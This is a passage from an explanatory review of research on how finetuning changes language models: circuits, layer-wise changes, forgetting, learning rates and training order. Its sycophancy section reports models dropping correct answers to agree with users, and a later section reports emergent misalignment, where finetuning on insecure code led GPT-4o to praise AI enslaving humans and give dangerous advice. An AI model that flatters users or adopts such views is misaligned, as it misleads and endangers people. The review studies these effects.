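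Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of where the model handles the fact. On all seven datasets, the base model's map correlated at about 0.98 or higher with the maps of an SFT version and the final instruct version. (Du and colleagues set the weaker half of each map's range to zero first, so the figure ignores differences among weak positions.)

Activations patched from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but those patched from the tuned model into the base model often failed. Tuning had apparently kept the old way of representing a fact and added new ones in the same places. The direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones stayed nearly the same after post-training, while the direction linked to refusing a request changed more.

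### Wrappers and strengthened circuits

The idea that finetuning leaves old abilities intact under a thin covering comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small models whose abilities they could control. One model learned in pretraining to count how often "a" occurs in a string, but had very little practice counting "b". They then finetuned it to count "b". In some runs, every finetuning string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

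Finetuning at a low learning rate seems to have made only a small, local addition to the network, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Removing only 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count "a" and weakened the ability to count "b". They found something similar in models that write short stories, which they finetuned to avoid plot twists and then trained on twists again. After 30 updates of this retraining, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a model that had seen no twists in pretraining.

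The counting experiment made a wrapper likely because its data allowed a shortcut based on an old ability. When pretraining had included more practice with "b" and the shortcut sometimes failed, the model learned to count "b" properly, which it could not do well before finetuning. The model with unmodified pretraining also reached 81% after 3,000 updates. The paper therefore contains evidence that finetuning can teach a new ability as well as add a wrapper to an old one.

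In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a full-sized model, LLaMA-7B. Their prompts described the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and then asked what one of the boxes contained. Using patching, they found a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out a task. It consisted of 72 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some heads work out the position of the correct object in the text, others pass that position on, and a last group retrieves the object.

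They then tested the same 72 heads in three finetuned versions of LLaMA, replacing the output of all other heads with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, full finetuning | 82% | 72% |

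Training on arithmetic improved a skill that was not in the training data, and the circuit LLaMA already had before finetuning accounts for much of the finetuned models' performance. Prakash and colleagues also copied the output of the fetching heads from the arithmetic models into LLaMA, which raised LLaMA's accuracy to the level of the arithmetic models. They conclude that finetuning enhanced an existing mechanism.

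The original circuit less clearly explains the improvement from finetuning. Goat scored 16 points higher than LLaMA, and the original 72 heads account for only 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. The added heads did the same kinds of work as the original heads, so "enhanced" is a fair description, but the circuit had more than doubled in size. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) goes further and describes the result as a new circuit, because finetuning added and removed many connections, mostly in the middle layers.

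Instruction tuning also affects how a model processes a request. According to the summary in Ren and Wang's *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that after tuning, attention heads capture more relationships involving instruction words, and feed-forward layers shift towards the tasks users ask for. The base model already has some of this sensitivity. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) found that adding an instruction to a sentence changed LLaMA's attention even without tuning, especially in the early layers. The effect faded in LLaMA's later layers but grew in those of two instruction-tuned versions. Those layers are closest to the output, so tuning may have given the instruction more influence over what the model writes.

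### Where SFT makes its changes

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo 2, choosing models with a published SFT-only version to isolate the effect of SFT. In the largest OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion weights and 64 layers, CKA between the base and SFT versions stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When they finetuned the 13-billion-weight model themselves, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

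The layers that change most are not necessarily the ones where training helps most, so large changes in the last layers, which turn the model's internal state into words, don't by themselves confirm the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on one part of the network at a time, keeping the number of trainable weights nearly constant. OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K with adapters in a single block of middle layers, and 28% with adapters in every layer. The 1-billion-weight model scored 13.5% with adapters in the last fifth of its layers, and 19% with adapters in every layer. The exact gaps may depend on LoRA's settings, but the pattern is consistent with the partial gain in mathematics from retraining Llama 2's output layer.

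They also swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions. The swaps they describe for the 13-billion-weight model changed its MMLU score by only 0.001 to 0.003. But SFT itself barely changed the MMLU score in Olmo 3 Instruct, so there was probably little for a swap to change.

Activations can also change substantially while their cosine similarity stays high. At a cosine of 0.96, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one has 28% of the new activation's length, because √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) examined such changes with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features correspond to something recognisable, such as programming syntax or polite phrasing.

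Chopra finetuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared activations before and after. The figures below are cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26, with a dictionary of 262,144 features.

| Task | Examples | Raw activations | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
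| Tool use | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A feature switches on only above a threshold, so a small shift in the activation can turn it on or off. This makes features a more sensitive measure, but a less reliable one. Google trained the autoencoder on the model before Chopra finetuned it, and an autoencoder can fit a model less well once the weights change. Chopra also started with the instruct version of Gemma, so the results describe narrow SFT on top of an assistant and provide little evidence about the step from a base model to an assistant.

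Chopra concludes that safety training acts on earlier layers than other training does, because it disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts amount to three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

### Conflicting facts

Sometimes a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, used this conflict to test whether instruction tuning builds a new circuit ("rewiring") or changes the strength of the old one ("gating"). A typical prompt stated that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then ended with "Lionel Messi plays the sport of" for the model to complete. A longer version surrounded the false claim with invented evidence. Each overlap in the table is the number of items shared by the base and instruct models' lists, divided by the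 number of distinct items across both lists.

| Model | Follows a false sentence, base → instruct | Follows a false passage, base → instruct | Overlap of top heads | Overlap of top 50 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

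Instruction-tuned models were much less likely to follow a false claim stated in a single bare sentence, but they still followed one made in a fluent passage. Largely the same attention heads determined whether a model followed the prompt before and after tuning. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer made the base models give that answer less often, by 31 to 83 percentage points, compared with 10 to 34 points for the instruct models. Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect.

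Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning gates the circuit. Their rule is based on the overlap between heads, so a model that kept its heads but changed all its connections would still count as gated. Qwen's connections did change, with only 28 of its top 50 kept. The task also favours gating, because the base model has both answers available and tuning only has to shift the balance between them. The result is good evidence of elicitation for this behaviour in models of 3 to 4 billion weights, but the rule and the task made any other result unlikely.

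### Agreeing with the user

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, here meaning that a model gives up a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiple-choice science questions with and without a wrong opinion in the prompt. They then copied the output of single attention heads from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much this reversed the shift towards the wrong answer.

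Some attention heads in the first 17 layers carry the user's opinion, and some in later layers retrieve the answer. On questions chosen because the user's opinion had changed the model's answer, patching four of the early heads cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

To find out whether post-training had created this mechanism, the researchers repeated the test on the base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both models. The late heads had almost identical effects before and after tuning. The ten strongest early heads in the instruct model each undid 11.6% of the shift on average, compared with 5.1% for the same heads in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the growth because it picks the heads that are strongest after tuning. A line fitted to all the early heads suggests an increase of about a third. Post-training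 seems to have amplified an undesirable tendency that the base model already had.

The apparent contradiction with the knowledge-conflict results, in which tuned models relied less on the prompt, may come from how the two studies presented the false claim. Pandere and colleagues gave both the base and tuned models plain text with no chat template, while Chen, Ying and colleagues put the claim in the user's turn when they tested the instruct model. Tuning may teach a model to give more weight to what a user says and less to stray sentences in a text. The difference in opinion heads between the base and instruct models may also partly reflect the format, since the base model's prompt had no template.

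### Old parts, new computations

Tuning can leave an attention pattern in place but change its role in the model's answers. Ren and Wang measured how much more confidently a model classifies a word as living or nonliving when the word has appeared before. They then disabled the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted this boost. In the Llama 3 8B base model, the boost fell from 6.89 to 2.62 (in log-probability units). In the instruct model, it started at 2.05 and fell only to 1.97. Most models of both kinds still attended to the earlier word, but in the instruct models this had little to do with the answer.

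Ren and Wang's result is about a change in processing, but the same reasoning applies to new skills. A network could in principle carry out a new procedure by passing different information between the same heads, just as a computer runs new programs on the same processor. Finding the same heads in both models is therefore weak evidence that the base model could already do the task. Overlap between connections is somewhat better evidence, though the information a connection carries can also change.

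Small weight changes, such as those from reinforcement learning in PRISM, are also an unreliable guide to how much the model's behavior changes, because their effects compound over a long answer. If a solution has 200 tokens and any wrong token ruins it, training that raises the chance of getting each token right from 98% to 99% raises the chance of a correct solution from about 2% to 13%.

These methods also can't compare circuits before and after finetuning for a skill that the base model lacks, which is the case that matters most to the dispute. Researchers can only trace a circuit in a base model for a task that it can already do at least some of the time. LLaMA could find the right box in 66% of cases before any finetuning, and the base models in the other two circuit studies could already produce both of the competing answers. None of these studies examined distilled reasoning models,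 which are the best candidates for new skills. Researchers could trace how such a model solves problems that its base model practically never solves, then test whether the base model has the same parts and connections.

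## What does further training damage, and does the order matter?

Further training can lower a model's scores on tasks it used to do well, even if it leaves the network's old parts in place. Sometimes the model has lost the ability. Other times it still has the ability, but the test prompt no longer brings it out, or the scoring software rejects the form of a correct answer. Trying another prompt or grader can often tell these cases apart.

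### Instruct models that score below their base models

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruct versions of models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion weights. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K with no worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 32.67 points below its base model, and Kimi K2 Instruct scored 31.2 points below its own. With eight worked examples, the gaps shrank to 3.9 and 2.1 points.

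The Llama base model solved 90.8% of the problems without examples, so the instruct version must have solved about 58%. With eight examples, the instruct version solved 91.5%. So few examples can't have taught it school mathematics, so it already had the ability, and most of the gap must come from the prompt, the sampling or the scoring.

The sampling favoured the base models. Munjal and colleagues started each base model attempt from a different likely first token and then always took the most likely next one, but they used ordinary random sampling for the instruct models. If an instruct model opens nearly every answer with the same words, its 20 attempts will resemble one another, while the base model's attempts have to differ. Munjal and colleagues left testing both kinds of model with the same method to future work.

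The measured gap also depended on the grader. On MATH500, Qwen3-14B's instruct version trailed its base model by 10.8 points under the standard grader and by 0.8 under another. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, six of eight base models outscored their instruct versions when the prompt included no examples. The largest gap, 33 points for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, looks unreliable because its listed base scores match those of SmolLM, a different model, in six of seven categories, which suggests a copying error.

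A loss in code models is harder to explain away. Programmers ask models for code in words, but they also use them in an editor to fill gaps between existing lines. Developers train many code models to do this during pretraining, using special tokens to mark the text before and after the gap. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested base and instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on gap-filling and on completing code from a written description. HumanEval Infilling and SAFIM test gap-filling. The scores are percentages, with the base model first.

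| Weights | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM | BigCodeBench, completion | ClassEval, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 26.2 → 29.6 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| 7 billion | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| 14 billion | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 59.6 |

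Completion improved at every size, but gap-filling got worse in all but the smallest model. Chang and colleagues read 50 failures from each 7-billion-weight model on HumanEval Infilling. Unneeded extra code caused 10% of the base model's failures and 48% of the instruct model's. The base GPT-3 also lost points because it kept writing after its answer, but here the instruct model did so more often than the base model. About half of the instruct model's failures were ordinary programming mistakes, so cutting off the extra code would recover only part of the loss.

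They also tuned the 7-billion-weight base model themselves, on 75,000 examples and then 110,000 more, and tested it 12 times during the process. After only 5% of the first set, it solved 81.7% of HumanEval's ordinary requests, the same share as at the end. Its average gap-filling score fell from 66.1 to about 64.7. Its BigCodeBench score fell from 39.7 to 27.9, although Alibaba's instruct version had gained almost seven points on that test. What a model loses evidently depends largely on the choice of tuning data.

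### Confidence and variety

Tuned models also tend to be less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less closely. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after post-training. That post-training included reinforcement learning, so SFT may not be the main cause.

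SFT on its own can reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang et al., 2025) found that pass@1 rose during SFT on reasoning while pass@k fell. That can happen when training makes a model solve some problems every time and others never. Averaging the final weights with those of an early checkpoint restored almost all of the lost pass@k.

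### How much does SFT forget?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities while training on new data. The reported losses from narrow SFT are often large. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), scores on general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. Such losses matter most when one request needs both old and new skills, such as solving a mathematics problem and answering only in lowercase letters.

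Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on instruct models. The SFT data were correct answers written by a larger Llama model. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
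|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, precise constraints | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, precise constraints | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for something measurable that predicts forgetting under either method. The best predictor was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task:

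KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y|x) log [p₀(y|x) / p(y|x)]

Here p₀ is the model before training and p is the model after training. The sum runs over possible answers y, and the result is averaged over the new task's prompts x. Computing this quantity requires no data from the old tasks. In experiments with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, a curve fitted to it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues got a cleaner result from a toy experiment. They trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then finetuned it to tell even digits from odd. Any even label counted as right for an even digit, so many solutions were equally correct. KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while no measure of weight change explained more than 58%. The researchers then worked out which correct labels would give the lowest KL. SFT on those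 labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Ordinary SFT used the same loss function, so its greater forgetting came from the labels.

A small calculation shows why a model's own answers are gentle training data. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers multiplies the probability of each by four, and the distance from the old model, measured as KL(p ‖ p₀), is log 4, or 1.39. Now suppose SFT pushes the model to give one particular teacher's answer, which it would have given 1% of the time. The distance is log 100, or 4.61. Both trained models always get the problem right, but the second has moved much further. (This calculation, like the proof in *RL's Razor*, uses KL in the opposite direction from the predictor. In the toy experiment the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.)

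A model can move this extra distance without learning anything useful. According to *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a case study of classification tasks, fitting a teacher's style is enough to cause forgetting, even when the teacher is always correct.

The answers also have to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues found that a model still forgot a good deal after SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model. When they sampled a new set at the start of each pass, the model forgot little or nothing and matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT. The link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

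### Is the learning rate to blame?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that these comparisons mostly tested SFT at bad settings. Researchers usually pick the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, Qwen2.5-7B trained to use tools scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. Joshi and colleagues also repeated the earlier study's MMLU run with Llama 3.1 8B, in which SFT had lowered scores on other tasks by 38.5 points. With different settings, SFT matched reinforcement learning on MMLU and lost almost nothing on the other tasks.

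Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern in four base models with 1 billion weights. At any given training loss, the runs with higher learning rates scored lower on general tests.

Training settings don't explain all of the damage. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a copy of the model that can see the example answer corrects them token by token. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change on old tasks.

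| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation and SFT perform about equally on chemistry. On the bar exam, the self-distilled model learned more and forgot less. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most 3 points, it gained 18.5 points, compared with 7.3 for SFT. Training on a model's own samples therefore seems to have an advantage on some tasks, but a much smaller one than the first comparisons suggested.

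Most of the losses were on tests that require the model to write something, such as code, mathematics, constrained answers and refusals. Multiple-choice scores for knowledge and common sense fell much less. This would fit a model that still has its knowledge but has become worse at producing a usable answer, though Joshi and colleagues leave this open.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

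More pretraining can improve a base model yet make it perform worse after instruction tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and fell to about the level of a version with half as much pretraining. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

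The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on the number of tokens per weight, a model of that size would reach the same point at about 16 trillion tokens. Meta has already trained a model of similar size, Llama 3 8B, on 15 trillion.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a simple approximation. Let Δ be the change that finetuning makes to the weights. At the end of pretraining the loss is nearly flat, so its first-order change is small, and the rise in pretraining loss is roughly

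½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ. Halving the distance cuts the damage to a quarter, which helps explain why low learning rates forget less. Doubling the curvature doubles the damage. If longer pretraining leaves the model in a sharper valley, the same finetuning will hurt it more.

Rofin and colleagues attribute the sharpness to the falling learning rate in pretraining. For a loss of ½cw² with a single weight w, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − ηc), where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature. If c exceeds 2/η, w grows in magnitude without limit. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharp regions of the loss, and lowering it lets the model settle into them. In SmolLM3, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, estimated sharpness was flat until the rate began to drop, and then sharpness and forgetting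 rose together. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

Watts and colleagues have more direct evidence because they changed the learning rate schedule. In models with 60 million weights, lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of training led to the least forgetting, while lowering it over the last 20% gave the best base model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that decay improves pretraining scores but makes the model adapt less well to finetuning. Decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because in a controlled experiment by Springer and colleagues, every small model finished with its learning rate at zero, and those with more pretraining were still more fragile.

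A developer can reduce the sharpness directly with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method computes each update at slightly perturbed weights, so training favours weights where small changes do little harm. Watts and colleagues used it for 50 billion tokens of mid-training on OLMo 2 1B. After SFT on mathematics, the model had forgotten 31% less than one trained with the standard recipe.

### Narrow training can change conduct broadly

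Finetuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the training data never mentions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. They asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, some praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the finetuned model's rate was roughly 6%.

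Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code was the same with or without that stated purpose, so the effect must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant writing it.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o that is active on text by morally dubious characters and becomes stronger after this kind of finetuning. Artificially strengthening the feature made a normal model misbehave, and training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior in a misaligned one. The paper proposes that the finetuning elicited a character the model had learned in pretraining.

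*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) offers an explanation for why the model doesn't simply learn to write bad code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, and could confine the bad behaviour to medicine only by penalising changes in the models' answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the models learned general misconduct, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights.

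Further training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their measures of forgetting.

### Which stage should come first?

A company that wants to train a model on its own documents must choose between the base and instruct versions. Continued pretraining of an instruct model tends to erode its instruction following, because documents rarely contain a request followed by a helpful reply. Thomson Reuters had this problem despite heavy replay.

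The cleanest remedy is to train the base model on the documents and then run SFT. Xue and colleagues did this to supply missing background knowledge, repeating the original SFT afterwards, and raised medical, legal and financial scores. The SFT takes fairly little compute. Olmo 3 Instruct's final SFT set, for example, is less than 2% of the size of Thomson Reuters' continued pretraining data. But few companies release their post-training data, and an outside team would also have to repeat any preference training and reinforcement learning.

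A second remedy needs no post-training data. Shih-Cheng Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, continued pretraining a Llama 2 base model on Chinese text, then added the difference between Meta's chat and base weights:

W = W_adapted + (W_chat − W_base)

The resulting model could follow instructions and hold conversations in Chinese without any SFT of its own. Rearranging the terms gives W_chat + (W_adapted − W_base), which is the chat model plus the change that continued pretraining made to the base model. The base model had no assistant behavior to lose, so this change presumably damages that behavior less than continued pretraining of the chat model itself would. The sum is reliable only if the changes from chat tuning and continued pretraining interfere little with each other, which becomes less likely as continued pretraining gets longer. Thomson Reuters used a related method,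 averaging the weights from before and after continued pretraining.

The third option is to mix requests and answers into the documents. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models recalled far more facts after such mixing. This shows that mixing helps a model use new knowledge, but it is little evidence of how well mixing protects an existing assistant. The three sets of results come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies, but a team with access to good SFT data has the least reason to start from an instruct model.

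A developer that trains its own base model can introduce the specialist text even earlier, during pretraining. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, models whose pretraining data included a small share of domain text started finetuning with a lower loss on that text, needed less adjustment and forgot less, much as the bound on forgetting after mid-training would suggest. After finetuning, models with a 2% share scored several points higher on music, chemistry and mathematics questions than models trained on the text only during finetuning. Before finetuning, the two groups had about the same loss on general text.

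Order also matters between rounds of SFT, since each round can overwrite what the model learned in the one before. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and then on tool use. With a high learning rate in the second round, the model reached 64.26% on tool use but lost much of what it had learned about chemistry. It learned tool use and retained its chemistry knowledge when the second round used a lower learning rate and smaller batches.
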